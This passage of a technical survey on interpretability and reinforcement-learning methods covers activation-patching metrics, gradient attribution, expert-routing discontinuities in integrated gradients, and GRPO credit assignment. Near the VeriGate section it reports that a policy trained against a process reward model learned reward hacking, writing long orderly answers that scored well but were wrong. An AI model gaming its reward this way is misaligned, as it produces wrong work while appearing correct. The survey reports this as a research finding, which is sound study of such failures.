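Zhang and Nanda showed that the choice between two continuous scores could also change the result. They gave GPT-2 XL prompts such as "The Eiffel Tower is in" and patched its feed-forward layers, which process each token separately, in groups of five. The total effect at the subject's last token was 4.33 times the effect at its middle tokens when they scored the patches by the probability of the right answer, but only 1.22 times when they used the logit difference. A researcher using probability would have concluded that the model handles the fact mainly at the last token, even though the effects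 were much more even when measured by logit difference.

Measuring effects by probability can also miss components that work against the right answer. On the name task, the model gave the original right name a probability of only 0.03 on the corrupted prompt, so no patch could lower it by more than 0.03. Zhang and Nanda counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the average, which here meant a drop of at least 0.027. Patching one head known to suppress the right name lowered the probability by 0.022, so the head went undetected. Measuring the logit difference, which has no lower bound, did detect it.

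### Margin-loss gradients and measured accuracy in translation

*Scaling Attention Head Analysis via Gradient-Based Attribution in Context-Aware Machine Translation* (Maka, Semerci and colleagues, September 2026) makes a larger comparison of gradients with actual changes in accuracy. It studies words that a model can translate only by looking at earlier text. English "it", for example, becomes "er", "sie" or "es" in German depending on the noun it stands for. The model receives several versions of a translation that differ in one word, and it is correct if it gives the right version the highest probability.

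The researchers intervene by forcing an attention head to put 99% of its attention on a chosen token, such as the noun that determines the pronoun, and then measure accuracy again. Testing all 384 heads of EuroLLM 1.7B, a small multilingual model, on 10 relations between tokens takes 3,840 evaluations of the whole dataset.

To predict the results, Maka and colleagues took the gradient of a margin loss with respect to the attention scores:

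L = max(0, P(best wrong word) − P(right word)).

The loss is zero when the model is right, and otherwise measures how far the right word scores below the model's top choice. Its gradient is therefore nonzero only on examples the model gets wrong, which are the ones where accuracy can improve. The gradients were averaged over the dataset and compared with the measured changes in accuracy.

The table gives the correlation for all head-relation combinations, and then for only those where accuracy rose. The last two columns give average precision at finding the combinations that clearly raised accuracy, for the margin loss and for a loss based only on the log-probability of the right word. Average precision is 1 if a method ranks all those combinations above the others.

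| Model and task in the study by Maka and colleagues | Correlation, all | Correlation, accuracy rose | Precision, margin loss | Precision, right word only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EuroLLM 1.7B, German pronouns, five sentences of context | 0.28 | 0.70 | 0.536 | 0.005 |
| EuroLLM 1.7B, German pronouns, one sentence of context | 0.35 | 0.62 | 0.571 | 0.004 |
| EuroLLM 9B, German pronouns (five relations) | 0.42 | 0.71 | 0.561 | 0.001 |
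| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, German pronouns | 0.13 | 0.75 | 0.584 | 0.020 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, French pronouns | 0.05 | 0.83 | 0.680 | 0.012 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, German verbs that English leaves out | 0.08 | 0.88 | 0.483 | 0.356 |
| Gemma 3 1B, German pronouns | 0.42 | 0.67 | 0.451 | 0.036 |

The correlation is only 0.05 to 0.42 over all combinations. It is 0.62 to 0.88 over those that raise accuracy, but nobody knows which ones will do so until after the intervention. Maka and colleagues suggest that the harmful cases follow a different mechanism, because forcing attention onto one token takes it away from others that the head may need.

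The ranking is more useful in practice. The researchers intervened only on the top 3% of combinations, which for EuroLLM 9B reduced the estimated compute time from 5,824 GPU-hours to 175. Without the wrong word, the gradients found almost none of the useful combinations in six of the seven settings.

Gradients for single examples were far less reliable than averaged gradients. Maka and colleagues set the attention of three heads to values from 1% to 99% and took the gradient at each. The averaged gradient changed steadily in one direction. For individual examples, the gradient went up and down and even changed sign, so the same head could appear helpful or harmful for one translation depending on the attention value at which they measured it.

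The margin loss also requires the model to make some mistakes. EuroLLM 1.7B was right 99.9% of the time on the name task, so almost no examples had a gradient. The researchers switched to the difference in log-probabilities between the two names, and the correlation with the measured change in logit difference was 0.67.

### No single answer position, no single wrong alternative

A long solution has no fixed position where we can measure a logit difference. For 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, the answer 79.637 usually takes several tokens, and their position depends on how much working the model wrote first. A patch that changes an early token can move the answer or prevent the model from reaching it. Corrupting the question doesn't provide a matched run, because the solutions to the original and corrupted questions soon differ in wording and length, so the 200th token of one has no natural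 counterpart in the other.

There is also no obvious wrong answer to subtract. Nobody can list every wrong number that might appear in the box, and the right one may be written in several ways. Some one-token tasks have many right and wrong answers too, but few enough to list. For sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17", Hanna and colleagues added up the probabilities of the endings 42 to 99 and subtracted those of 00 to 41.

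*Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning* (2026) extends the logit difference to short answers of several tokens. Its score is the total log-probability of the tokens in the model's own answer to a sum, minus the same total for the model's answer to that sum with a sign flipped. This works when the answer comes straight after the question. The score requires no reference answer, so it measures how much more probable the model's own answer is than the other one, whether or not its own answer is right.

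Reasoning may also be harder to attribute to individual components. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching* (2026) copied activations from runs with step-by-step reasoning into runs without it. Patching one head at a time produced no meaningful shift towards reasoning, so the researchers patched a group of heads together. They compared whole output distributions, so a yes-or-no threshold does not explain why the single patches failed.

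A researcher could still pair a right and a wrong solution to the same question and take the difference between their fixed-token scores. The result is smooth, but it adds up differences over thousands of tokens, many of which concern only wording. A component that favours "so" over "therefore" would get credit if the right solution happened to use "so", and could lose that credit if the same right solution were paired with a different wrong one.

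## Expert routing: an experiment on discrete choices inside the model

A fixed-token score treats the generated tokens as constants, so its gradient does not require differentiating through the choice of a token. But many language models also contain discrete choices inside the network, and these affect even the probability of a single token. In *The Attribution Contract*, Nguyen (2026) tested how these choices affect integrated gradients by letting them change in one condition and holding them fixed in the other.

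### How a router selects experts

In an ordinary layer, every token passes through the same feed-forward block. A mixture-of-experts layer has many smaller blocks, called experts, and a router, which gives each expert a score for the current token. Only the k experts with the highest scores run, which saves computation. Muennighoff, Soldaini and colleagues (2024), in *OLMoE*, built the open model that Nguyen used, OLMoE-1B-7B. It has 64 experts in each layer and runs 8 of them for each token, so it uses only 1.3 billion of its 6.9 billion parameters at a time. The output of a layer is

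output(x) = Σ pᵢ(x) Eᵢ(x), summed over the 8 experts with the highest scores,

where Eᵢ(x) is the output of expert i and pᵢ(x) is its weight, which comes from a softmax over the scores of all 64 experts.

The weights vary smoothly with x, but the set of experts in the sum changes abruptly. If the eighth and ninth experts both have weights close to 0.05, a tiny change in x can swap them, replacing 0.05 times one expert's output with 0.05 times the other's. The layer's output then jumps unless the two experts produce the same result.

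Shazeer, Mirhoseini and colleagues (2017) acknowledged in *Outrageously Large Neural Networks* that selecting the top k experts creates "some theoretically scary discontinuities", but they had not seen these cause problems in practice. They could still train the router by ordinary backpropagation, because the weights of the selected experts have derivatives. *Geometric and Stochastic Analysis of Discontinuities in Sparse Mixture-of-Experts* (Tran Huu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes how the possible inputs to a layer divide into regions, each with its own set of active experts. The layer's output is smooth inside a region and jumps at the borders, where an active expert's score ties with an inactive one's. The borders have zero volume, so a randomly chosen input almost never lies on one, but a path from one input to another can cross many.

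### Why more steps do not help

Integrated gradients follows such a path. As an example, suppose a layer runs one expert at a time with a weight of 1, and an activation h moves from its reference value of 0 to its actual value of 1. The router selects expert A when h is below 0.5 and expert B otherwise. The output F is 1 + h with expert A and 2 + 4h with expert B.

F rises from 1 to 6, a change of 5. Its slope is 1 on the first half of the path and 4 on the second, so the average slope is 2.5 and h receives a score of 2.5. The missing 2.5 is the jump at h = 0.5, where F goes from 1.5 to 4. Sampling the slope at 20 evenly spaced points, ending at h = 1, gives a score of 2.65. With 200 points it is 2.515, and with 2,000 it is 2.5015. More points bring the score closer to the average slope, but neither slope includes the jump.

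Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding MoE Decisions Beyond Gradients*, give the general formula for a path with finitely many jumps:

F(end) − F(start) = integral of the slope + sum of the jumps.

They prove that finer steps converge to the first term only. This undermines the standard advice for integrated gradients. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017), which introduced the method, recommends checking that the scores add up to the change in output and using more steps if they do not. It reports that 20 to 300 steps usually brought the sum within 5%. But its proof of completeness assumes that F is continuous everywhere, and a network with top-k routing is not.

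### Recomputed and frozen routing

Nguyen ran integrated gradients on 60 short factual questions from the Natural Questions dataset. OLMoE-1B-7B answered each question greedily in at most 16 tokens, and F was the logit of each answer token. Each input token was scored through its embedding, the list of numbers that represents it when it enters the network. The reference was an embedding of zeros. The experiment therefore assigned credit to text rather than internal components, but the path integral works the same way for both.

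In one condition, the router selected experts again at every step along the path. In the other, Nguyen saved the selection from the real input and reused it at every step, while the weights of those experts could still change. The completeness residual is the share of the change in F that the scores don't account for. Nguyen summed the absolute errors over the answer tokens and divided by the total absolute change, so the residual can exceed 100%.

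With recomputed routing, the median residual was 56% at 20 steps, 121% at 50 and 47% at 200. With frozen routing, it fell from 37% at 50 steps to 17% at 200. Frozen routing gave the lower residual on all 60 questions at 50 steps and on 57 of them at 200. A bug is unlikely to explain these results, because the same code satisfied completeness to within one part in 100,000 on a linear model.

The experiment does not cleanly separate the jumps from ordinary sampling error. In the example with two experts, the score settles at the wrong value, but on OLMoE the recomputed residual had not settled after 200 steps, and the frozen one was still falling. Pilot runs on two other mixture-of-experts models, Qwen1.5-MoE and Mixtral, had the same unstable residuals. Freezing changed them substantially but did not bring them close to zero. Nguyen also tested a model that fills in masked text over several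 rounds, with the filling order fixed during attribution. Its residual mostly fell with more steps, from 27% at 128 steps to 13% at 2,048 in one version. That model also differs from OLMoE in its architecture and training data, so the comparison is only weak support.

In a cleaner test, Xu and colleagues replaced up to three of a model's selected experts and predicted the change in the logit difference between the right answer and its strongest competitor. They based the prediction on the slope and curvature of this difference at several points between the outputs of the original and replacement experts. Using 20 points instead of 5 changed the average error from 0.05692 to 0.05691 in Qwen3.6, and from 0.115 to 0.113 in Gemma 4. But when they stopped later layers from switching experts, the error of the five-point prediction fell from 0.0553 to 0.00025 in Qwen3.6 and from 0.1215 to 0.0014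 in Gemma 4. Five points were therefore enough to predict the smooth part of the response, and nearly all the error came from expert switches in later layers.

### What freezing changes

Freezing the routing also changes the quantity that the scores explain. If expert B stays selected in the earlier example, F is 2 + 4h along the whole path and rises from 2 to 6. Integrated gradients gives h a score of 4, which satisfies completeness for the frozen model, but the real model's output changes by 5.

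In Qwen3.6, fixing later routing changed the effects of individual interventions more than it changed their average effect. On average, the interventions had 91% as large an effect when later routing was fixed. But Xu and colleagues report that fixing the routing changed the effect of an intervention by 0.058 logits on average, which is more than half the average effect of 0.108 logits.

Engineers face the same trade-off in reinforcement learning. *Group Sequence Policy Optimization* (2025) reports that in one 48-layer model, about 10% of the experts selected for the same text changed after each training update. It also describes an earlier remedy, Routing Replay, which reuses the old selection during the update. Zheng, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs*, explain that replay makes the approximation behind the training formula more accurate, but for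 a policy that differs from the one the model follows with its own routing. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Router Drift Control*, add that replay leaves out gradients from experts that the current router would have selected. They instead discard the 8% of responses with the most routing disagreement and leave the routing free on the rest.

Another option is to add the jumps back. *An exploration of the influence of path choice in game-theoretic attribution algorithms* (2020) describes a version of integrated gradients for decision trees that does this. When a jump depends on a single input, that input gets all the credit. A router's score depends on the whole hidden state, so there is usually no single number to credit. Xu and colleagues estimated the effect of switches from the router's scores and the experts' outputs, which cut the error of the five-point prediction by 22–63%. However,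 their method currently takes more compute than carrying out the interventions.

*ReMoE* (2024) removes the jumps from the model with a router that lowers an expert's weight to zero before dropping the expert. That router needs its own training, so it can't be used to explain a model that already uses top-k selection.

### Five choices that define an attribution

Nguyen argues that an attribution score has no definite meaning until the researcher specifies five things, abbreviated SCOPE: the score, the conditioning (what stays fixed), the output to explain, the process that generates it, and the elements eligible for credit. These make up the "attribution contract" in the paper's title. The table applies them to a solution that a verifier has checked.

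| Choice | Attribution with the text fixed | Attribution with the text generated again |
|---|---|---|
| Score | Log-probability of the finished text, or of its answer | Share of solutions the verifier accepts |
| Conditioning | The question and the generated tokens | The question only |
| Output | One particular solution | The verdicts on all the solutions the model might write |
| Process | One pass over known text | Sampling token by token, followed by a check |
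| Eligible for credit | Neurons, heads or features | Neurons, heads or features |

Suppose one component helps with the subtraction in 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, and the score is the log-probability of the boxed answer, 79.637. If the generated text is held fixed, it already contains the intermediate result, −661.119, and the model only has to add 740.756. Disabling the component may therefore hardly change the score. If the model instead rewrites the solution without the component, it might get −661.129 and box a wrong answer as a result. The component would receive little credit in the first case and a great deal in the second. Scoring the whole text would give the component some credit for the digits of −661.119, but would also credit components that only affect the wording.

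*Thought Branches* (2025) argues that a single chain of reasoning is not enough to interpret a reasoning model, because the model samples from a distribution of possible chains. The method regenerates the text from different points and compares the continuations. In one application, sentences about self-preservation had little effect on the model's final decision.

Which tokens are eligible for credit also matters, because generated tokens are inputs to later predictions. When generated tokens were eligible in Nguyen's experiments, they received 29% of the total absolute credit, more than the 25% that went to the question. Excluding them changed which parts of the prompt seemed important. The rank correlation between the two sets of prompt-token scores was 0.63, where 1 means an identical order, and the top five tokens overlapped by 56% on average. If a model puts an invented name in a summary,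 most of the credit for that name may go to the preceding words of the summary, but the source document may still have influenced the name through those words.

### Three scores for the same token

The choice of score alone can change the ranking. Nguyen compared attributions of an answer token's logit, log-probability and probability.

| Scores that Nguyen compared | Rank correlation | Overlap of the top five |
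|---|---|---|
| Logit and log-probability | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| Logit and probability | 0.62 | 0.54 |
| Log-probability and probability | 0.47 | 0.43 |

The log-probability differs from the logit because it also falls when other tokens' logits rise. The disagreement between probability and log-probability is more surprising, since the two always rise together. At any single point, the slope of the probability P is P times the slope of log P, so both give the same ranking. But P changes along a path, and the probability gives more weight to the parts where P is high.

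For example, suppose P rises from 0.001 to 0.1 on the first half of the path, entirely because of one word, and from 0.1 to 0.9 on the second half, entirely because of another. In log-probability, the first word receives 4.6 and the second 2.2. In probability, the first word receives 0.099 and the second 0.8, so the ranking reverses.

### Useful rankings without completeness

A ranking can be useful even when completeness fails. Nguyen tested the OLMoE rankings by deletion and insertion. Deletion removes the highest-ranked input tokens first and measures how fast the score falls, while insertion adds them back in the same order. The rankings beat random ones on 91% of answer tokens under deletion and 78% under insertion. The size of the residual correlated only weakly with how well a ranking did (−0.26 and −0.22).

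A ranking can beat random order and still miss many of the largest effects. Xu and colleagues tested how well the five-point prediction identified the five combinations of expert replacements, out of 32, that had the largest effects. It found 63% of them in Qwen3.6 and 78% in Gemma 4, compared with 16% for a random guess. When later layers could not switch experts, it found 100% in Qwen3.6 and 98% in Gemma 4.

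Completeness does not guarantee a useful ranking either. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that complete and linear methods, including integrated gradients, can do no better than random guessing at inferring how a model behaves. They argue that once a researcher has defined the task precisely, running the model repeatedly can work better than many attribution methods.

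### From experts to tokens

Greedy decoding produces the same kind of jump as top-k routing. If the model regenerated its text greedily at every step along a path, integrated gradients would miss the effect of every token change, however many steps the researcher used. Fixing the text, like freezing the router, removes the jumps but also changes the quantity that the scores explain.

The analogy is weaker when the model samples its tokens. OLMoE's router always selects the same experts for the same input, which leaves no average over selections to differentiate. A sampled token has a probability, which the score-function estimator uses to estimate the gradient of average success. Nguyen's residuals therefore don't imply that policy-gradient attributions fail to add up. Routers can also sample, and Shazeer and colleagues mention earlier researchers who trained on-off gates with a method like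 REINFORCE.

The residuals are also a poor guide to how large the error would be for tokens. An expert switch replaces the lowest-weighted of the selected experts, and the weights of the others still carry a gradient through the router. A different token can change the rest of the solution, and the drawn token carries no gradient. Nguyen measured changes in logits, as did Xu and colleagues, so their results don't show how often an expert switch turns a right answer into a wrong one.

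## GRPO: how one verdict per answer trains every layer

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which DeepSeek researchers introduced in 2024, is the standard way to train a language model against a verifier. It uses the score-function estimator, so it never differentiates the verdict. It computes its reward baseline from the model's other answers to the same question.

### One group, step by step

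This is one update with a group of four answers. Real training runs often draw 8 or 16.

1. The model samples four complete answers to one question.
2. The verifier checks them and returns 1, 0, 0 and 0.
3. The training program standardises the verdicts. It subtracts their mean, 0.25, and divides by their standard deviation, √(0.25 × 0.75) = 0.433. The right answer gets an advantage of 0.75/0.433 = 1.73, and each wrong answer gets −0.25/0.433 = −0.58.
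4. Every token receives the advantage of its answer. If the right answer has 400 tokens, all 400 get 1.73, including the full stops.
5. The program multiplies each token's log-probability by its advantage, adds up the results and runs a backward pass. This produces a derivative for every weight in every layer, and the optimiser adjusts the weights to raise the total.

The total in the last step is

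L = (1/G) Σᵢ Aᵢ Σₜ log p(xᵢₜ | earlier tokens),

where G is the number of answers and Aᵢ is the advantage of answer i. The advantages are constants here, so the backward pass differentiates only the log-probabilities. *DeepSeek-R1* and many later projects add two safeguards. Clipping limits how far repeated updates on the same answers can change a token's probability, and has no effect on the first update. A KL penalty discourages the policy from moving far from a fixed reference model.

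Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, rewrite the update for a group with k right answers as

update = σ × (average score of right answers − average score of wrong answers), with σ = √(k(G − k))/G.

The score of an answer is the derivative of its total log-probability. In the example, σ is 0.433. Only differences between right and wrong answers count. If all four answers open with the same 50 tokens, those tokens have the same derivatives in each answer, and the four advantages add up to zero, so the opening gets no net credit. The original version of GRPO divides each answer's sum by its length, which makes this cancellation inexact.

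All tokens that differ between the answers get credit or blame, whether or not they mattered. *Token-Level Credit Assignment via In-Context Value Learning* (2026) describes this as treating every step as equally responsible. A separate network could give tokens different advantages by estimating the chance of success at each token, but errors in those estimates can bias the gradient.

### What standardising changes

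The group mean includes the answer's own verdict, although a reward baseline should not depend on the answer it is used to judge. Bay and Yearick show that this only rescales the update: subtracting the group mean gives (G − 1)/G times the result of subtracting the mean of the other answers' verdicts. For the right answer in the example, the other verdicts average 0, so subtracting their mean would give 1, while subtracting the group mean gives 0.75.

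Dividing by the standard deviation has a larger effect. *GradAlign* (Yang, Du and colleagues, 2026) proves that the estimator is unbiased for the gradient of average accuracy if it omits this division, clipping and the KL penalty, and if the answers come from the current policy. With the division, the expected gradient for each question changes in length but keeps its direction. The direction is guaranteed only when rewards have two values, and the paper gives a counterexample for other rewards. In the earlier two-method example, the true slope at h = 0 is 0.175 and the success rate is 0.55, which gives a standard deviation of 0.497. With large groups, the standardised estimate averages 0.175/0.497 = 0.352.

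Across many questions, the division can change even the direction, because it gives some questions more weight. An equal gain in success rate counts 2.3 times as much on a question the model solves 5% or 95% of the time as on one it solves half the time. Bay and Yearick calculated the effect for Big-Math, a set of 215,608 problems that Llama-3.1-8B had attempted 64 times each. Assuming very large groups, problems with success rates below 10% or above 90% supplied 13.9% of the total gradient without the division and 24.7% with it. In a simulated training run with groups of eight, the shares were 14.3% and 17.0%. Dr. GRPO, a GRPO variant, leaves the division out.

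### Groups in which every verdict agrees

If the four verdicts are all 0 or all 1, each verdict equals the mean and the standard deviation is 0. The program then sets every advantage to 0 by convention, to avoid dividing by zero. *ExTra* (2026) proves that in this case the reward contributes no gradient and any update from that group comes from the KL penalty. This penalty can pull the policy back towards the reference model and undo learning on hard questions.

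If the model solves a question with probability p, the chance that a group of G answers is unanimous is

p^G + (1 − p)^G.

With groups of eight, the chance that every answer gets the same verdict is 0.8% for a question the model solves half the time and 66% for one it solves 5% of the time. Bay and Yearick estimate that 44% of Big-Math problems would give Llama-3.1-8B no signal in groups of eight, and 17% would give none even in groups of 64. They describe 11.2% as unanimous at any group size because all 64 recorded attempts agreed, but that figure is probably too high. A model with a 1% chance of success fails 64 times in a row about half the time, and a larger group would sometimes include a success.

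Losing the training signal matters more on hard questions, since the model has little left to learn from questions it always solves. In *VeriGate*, Agrawal, Liu and Huang (2026) measured how often Qwen2.5-Instruct models received no reward on two sets of maths problems.

| Model and problems | No reward before training | No reward after one pass of GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, MATH | 45.6% | 39.9% |
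| 7B, MATH | 41.7% | 39.3% |
| 1.5B, DAPO-MATH | 82.9% | 78.2% |
| 7B, DAPO-MATH | 79.2% | 77.5% |

GRPO can also run out of signal as the model improves, because more groups contain only correct answers. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, therefore recommends logging, from the first step, the share of groups whose answers all get the same verdict.

### VeriGate's step scores for all-wrong groups

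VeriGate uses ordinary GRPO when a group has both right and wrong answers. If all the answers are wrong, it uses a process reward model, a neural network trained to score individual steps of reasoning. Each step's value is the sum of its own score and the scores of all later steps in the answer. The method standardises these values across the group and uses each step's result as the advantage for every token in that step, so a good opening can receive credit even when the answer is wrong.

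Summing the scores from each step to the end tends to give early steps positive advantages and late steps negative ones, even when all the steps are equally good. For example, if every step of a four-step answer scores 0.5, the first step has a value of 2.0 and the last has 0.5.

Agrawal and colleagues trained the models on MATH with eight answers per question and tested them on six sets of maths problems. These are the 1.5B model's average accuracies, giving each test equal weight:

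| Training method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| GRPO | 24.8% |
| Dr. GRPO | 26.6% |
| Process reward model in place of the verifier, one score per answer | 10.0% |
| The same, but only for all-wrong groups | 26.7% |
| VeriGate's step scores for every group | 21.7% |
| VeriGate | 27.8% |

The 1.5B model gains 3.0 percentage points over GRPO, and the 7B model gains 1.6. The headline gains of about 20% and 12% are averages of relative improvements, which give great weight to tests with low scores. For example, the 7B model's accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 6.67% to 10%, which is one more question out of 30 but counts as a 50% improvement. More than two thirds of the 1.5B model's gain came from a single test, on which its accuracy rose from 15.1% to 27.7%.

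The verifier matters more than how the step scores are combined. When the process reward model replaced the verifier entirely, the language model learned to write long, orderly answers that scored well but were wrong. DeepSeek avoided neural reward models because of this kind of reward hacking.

DAPO, another variant of GRPO, discards unanimous groups and samples more questions until it has enough mixed groups. In Bay and Yearick's simulation, it improved fastest on the hardest questions but needed 3.5 times as much sampling. When every answer in a group is correct, *Gradients Know What Outcomes Don't* (2026) gives a bonus to answers whose gradients point in a similar direction to that of an expert's solution.

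### How the backward pass moves through the text

Attention connects positions, so a backward pass from the 300th token reaches activations at the 50th. It gives derivatives to the hidden states of every layer at the 300th position and of every layer except the last at the 50th, because the last layer's hidden state at each position gets its derivative only from the token predicted there. The total includes every token's log-probability, so a single advantage can adjust weights throughout the network.

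The tokens stay fixed during this pass. If the 50th token was "7", GRPO gets information about what would have followed an "8" only if the sampling routine draws an "8" in another answer.

### The value-gradient hypothesis

Older reinforcement learning algorithms often train a second network, called a critic, to estimate the value of a state, which is the average reward the policy will earn from there. GRPO has no critic. Asadulaev and colleagues suggest that it doesn't need one because its backward pass already carries something close to the gradient of the value with respect to the hidden state.

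Their argument starts from a model in which everything is continuous. The state sₜ and some random noise determine an action aₜ, the state and action determine the next state, and the reward changes smoothly with both. Once the noise has been drawn, the whole run is a smooth function, and the chain rule can go from the reward back to the beginning. This gives a pathwise gradient. The derivative of the future reward Rₜ with respect to the state at step t is the costate:

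λₜ = ∂Rₜ/∂sₜ = (effect of sₜ on the immediate reward) + (effect of sₜ on sₜ₊₁)ᵀ λₜ₊₁.

The formula omits an optional discount on later rewards. It works backwards from the last step, where there is no future reward. The costate is specific to one run, but its average over the noise equals the gradient of the value.

In a real language model, the backward pass omits whatever effect a state has through the sampled token. Asadulaev and colleagues call this omission the sampling gap and bound its size at each step:

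‖missing derivative‖ ≤ C √(H / log |V|),

where |V| is the number of tokens in the vocabulary, C is a constant, and H is the entropy of the next-token distribution, a measure of its uncertainty. When the model is almost certain of the next token, a slight change in the logits will rarely change the draw, so little is missing. An even choice between two tokens gives a bound about nine times as large as a choice with probabilities of 0.999 and 0.001. Pretrained models are confident about most tokens, so Asadulaev and colleagues conclude that most of the signal survives.

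### Why the argument does not carry over to a verifier

Asadulaev and colleagues use a lemma to connect GRPO with the continuous model. Under this lemma, the score-function and pathwise gradients have the same average if the action is a mean plus random noise and the reward is differentiable in the action.

Suppose the action is x = θ + z, where z is standard normal noise, and the reward is −x². At θ = 1, the true slope of the average reward is −2. The pathwise estimate, −2x, averages −2 with a variance of 4. The score-function estimate, −x² × (x − 1), also averages −2, but its variance is 30. The pathwise estimate is less noisy because it uses the slope of the reward as well as its value.

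If the reward is instead a verdict that is 1 when x is positive and 0 otherwise, the true slope at θ = 1 is 0.242, and the score-function estimator still recovers it. The pathwise estimate is zero in every run because the verdict is flat on both sides of the jump. A language model also fails the other condition, since adding a little noise to a "7" does not produce another token.

The derivation has further problems. Asadulaev and colleagues apply the lemma with the advantage multiplied by the individual token's reward, which GRPO does not do. When the only reward is a verdict at the end, that product is zero for every token but the last. They also define the real model's costate at the final layer. But in their own transformer equation, each layer takes input only from the layer below it, so later positions never use a final-layer state, and credit can pass through attention only from states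 in lower layers. The constant C in the entropy bound also contains a factor of 1/τ, where τ is the temperature of a smoothed version of sampling. As the smoothed version approaches real sampling, τ goes to zero and the bound goes to infinity.

The score-function estimator is unbiased for the real model with discrete tokens, under the conditions Yang and colleagues list, so the sampling gap is not an error in GRPO. The gap measures how far the backward signal in a single run is from the pathwise gradient of a different, continuous model. In the two-method example, h affects only the choice of the first token, so attention carries none of its effect and the gap accounts for all of it. The score-function estimate still averages exactly 0.175, because runs with methods A and B receive different verdicts.

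Asadulaev and colleagues tested a prediction of the hypothesis on 20 checkpoints saved during the pretraining of OLMo-2 1B, a small open model. The task was to repeat a label from A to D given in the prompt. They scored each checkpoint by how much usable value-gradient signal it had and how much reward it could still gain by producing its better answers more often, then trained it with GRPO for 10 to 30 updates. The rank correlation between this score and the average reward gain was about 0.60. Combining the score with the reward before training gave a correlation of 0.73 with the reward after training, but a checkpoint that starts with a high reward is likely to end with one.

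The reward in this test was the probability of the correct label, which is differentiable, and the answer was a single token, so the test involved no verifier or chain of sampled tokens. It supports the claim that gradient signal and room for improvement help predict the gains from training, but it is not evidence that attention carries credit across a long solution.

### Making the tokens continuous

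Instead of treating the continuous model as an analogy, an engineer can build one. The Gumbel-softmax method adds random noise gᵢ from a fixed distribution, the Gumbel distribution, to each logit ℓᵢ and then applies a softmax:

wᵢ = exp((ℓᵢ + gᵢ)/τ) / Σⱼ exp((ℓⱼ + gⱼ)/τ).

Choosing the token with the largest ℓᵢ + gᵢ would be the same as ordinary sampling. The softmax instead returns a mixture, such as 0.9 of "7" and 0.1 of "8", and the network's input is the average of their embeddings with those weights. The mixture changes smoothly with the logits, so a pathwise gradient exists. At low temperatures, almost all the weight goes to one token.

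A straight-through estimator feeds the most heavily weighted token into the network but uses the derivatives of the mixture of tokens in the backward pass. The model then reads and writes real text, but the derivatives come from a different function.

Both methods give biased gradient estimates. In the two-method example, we can replace the verdict with the smooth reward 0.2 + 0.7w, where w is the weight on method A. The true slope for discrete choices at h = 0 is 0.175. The Gumbel-softmax estimate averages 0.117 at τ = 1 and 0.174 at τ = 0.1, while its variance rises from 0.003 to 0.17. Lowering τ therefore removes most of the bias, but makes the estimate noisier than the score-function estimate with a reward baseline, whose variance was 0.031.

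In *GRADE*, Nel (2026) used both methods to train Qwen3-4B to continue film reviews in a positive tone, with a neural reward model as judge. The straight-through version earned an average reward of 0.763, compared with 0.617 for REINFORCE, and Nel reports that its gradient variance was more than 14 times lower. The version without straight-through earned 0.590, and its gradient variance was 68.4, compared with 0.05 for REINFORCE. Nel also argues that, under mild conditions, a Gumbel-softmax gradient never has a higher variance than a policy gradient, but this did not hold in the experiment.

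The reward model had to accept mixtures of tokens and use the same vocabulary as the policy. A verifier that searches for a boxed answer and compares strings cannot accept such mixtures. The straight-through version gives the verifier real text to check, but the backward pass must still start from the derivative of the verdict, which is zero or undefined.

The same trick can still help when a verifier supplies the reward, as long as the gradient starts somewhere other than the verdict. In *The Weight of Silence* (2026), a chess model produces four internal "thoughts" before writing. Ordinary GRPO adjusted only how the model used these thoughts when it wrote. A straight-through step let the gradient continue from the log-probabilities of the written words back into the thoughts, and the verdict entered only through the advantage. *SofT-GRPO* (2025) also combines GRPO with Gumbel noise, for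 models that reason in mixtures of tokens.

*Slaying the Hydra* (Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues, 2026) applies a straight-through estimator to attribution. The method learns a number for each attention head, uses these numbers and Gumbel noise to draw sets of heads, and patches the heads in each set together. The gradient then raises the numbers for heads in sets with large effects. Patching several heads together can reveal effects that a backup head would hide if each head were patched alone. But the experiments use a logit difference at the last position as the outcome. If the outcome were a verdict, the gradient with respect to the selection would be zero.

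### "Gradient attribution" as a question about training

In *The Two-Stage Decision-Sampling Hypothesis*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use "gradient attribution" to mean finding which part of the policy an objective trains. Attribution usually means finding which component caused an answer. They divide the policy into a sampling policy, which writes a candidate solution, and a decision policy, which accepts it or tries again. The division is conceptual, since one network does both. In practice, they identify decisions by phrases such as "Let me recompute".

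GRPO multiplies the log-probabilities of solution tokens and decision tokens by the same advantage, which Zhao and colleagues call balanced attribution. They call the KL penalty unbalanced because it adds up hundreds of terms for a solution but only one for a decision. They argue that the penalty therefore restrains the sampling policy and leaves the decision policy free to improve. But the reward gradient also has a term for every token, and so hundreds for each solution. Using the same advantage for every token therefore doesn't guarantee that the two policies receive updates of equal size.

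They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to multiply four-digit by five-digit numbers and tested it on other lengths. On three-digit by five-digit products, reinforcement learning and imitation of solutions with self-corrections gave similar accuracy, at 92% and 94%. On three-digit by six-digit products, accuracy was 90% after reinforcement learning and 49% after imitation, and on three-digit by nine-digit products it was 34% and 0%.

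Zhao and colleagues traced much of the difference to the model's decisions to accept or reject its own answers. After reinforcement learning, the model rejected 40–60% of its wrong first answers even on the harder problems, while the model trained by imitation rejected almost none. If half of all attempts are right and the model always accepts a right answer, rejecting half of the wrong ones raises its final accuracy from 50% to 67%. Zhao and colleagues measured the trained model's behaviour but not the gradients that their explanation depends on, and they did not look for the neurons or heads that carry out the decisions.

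## VeriFree: replacing the verdict with the probability of a known answer

Some of the noise in GRPO comes from sampling the answer at the end of a trajectory, since the same reasoning can lead to a right answer in one run and a wrong one in the next. When the dataset contains the right answer, we can skip this sampling and instead compute the probability that the model writes that answer after its reasoning, which is differentiable.

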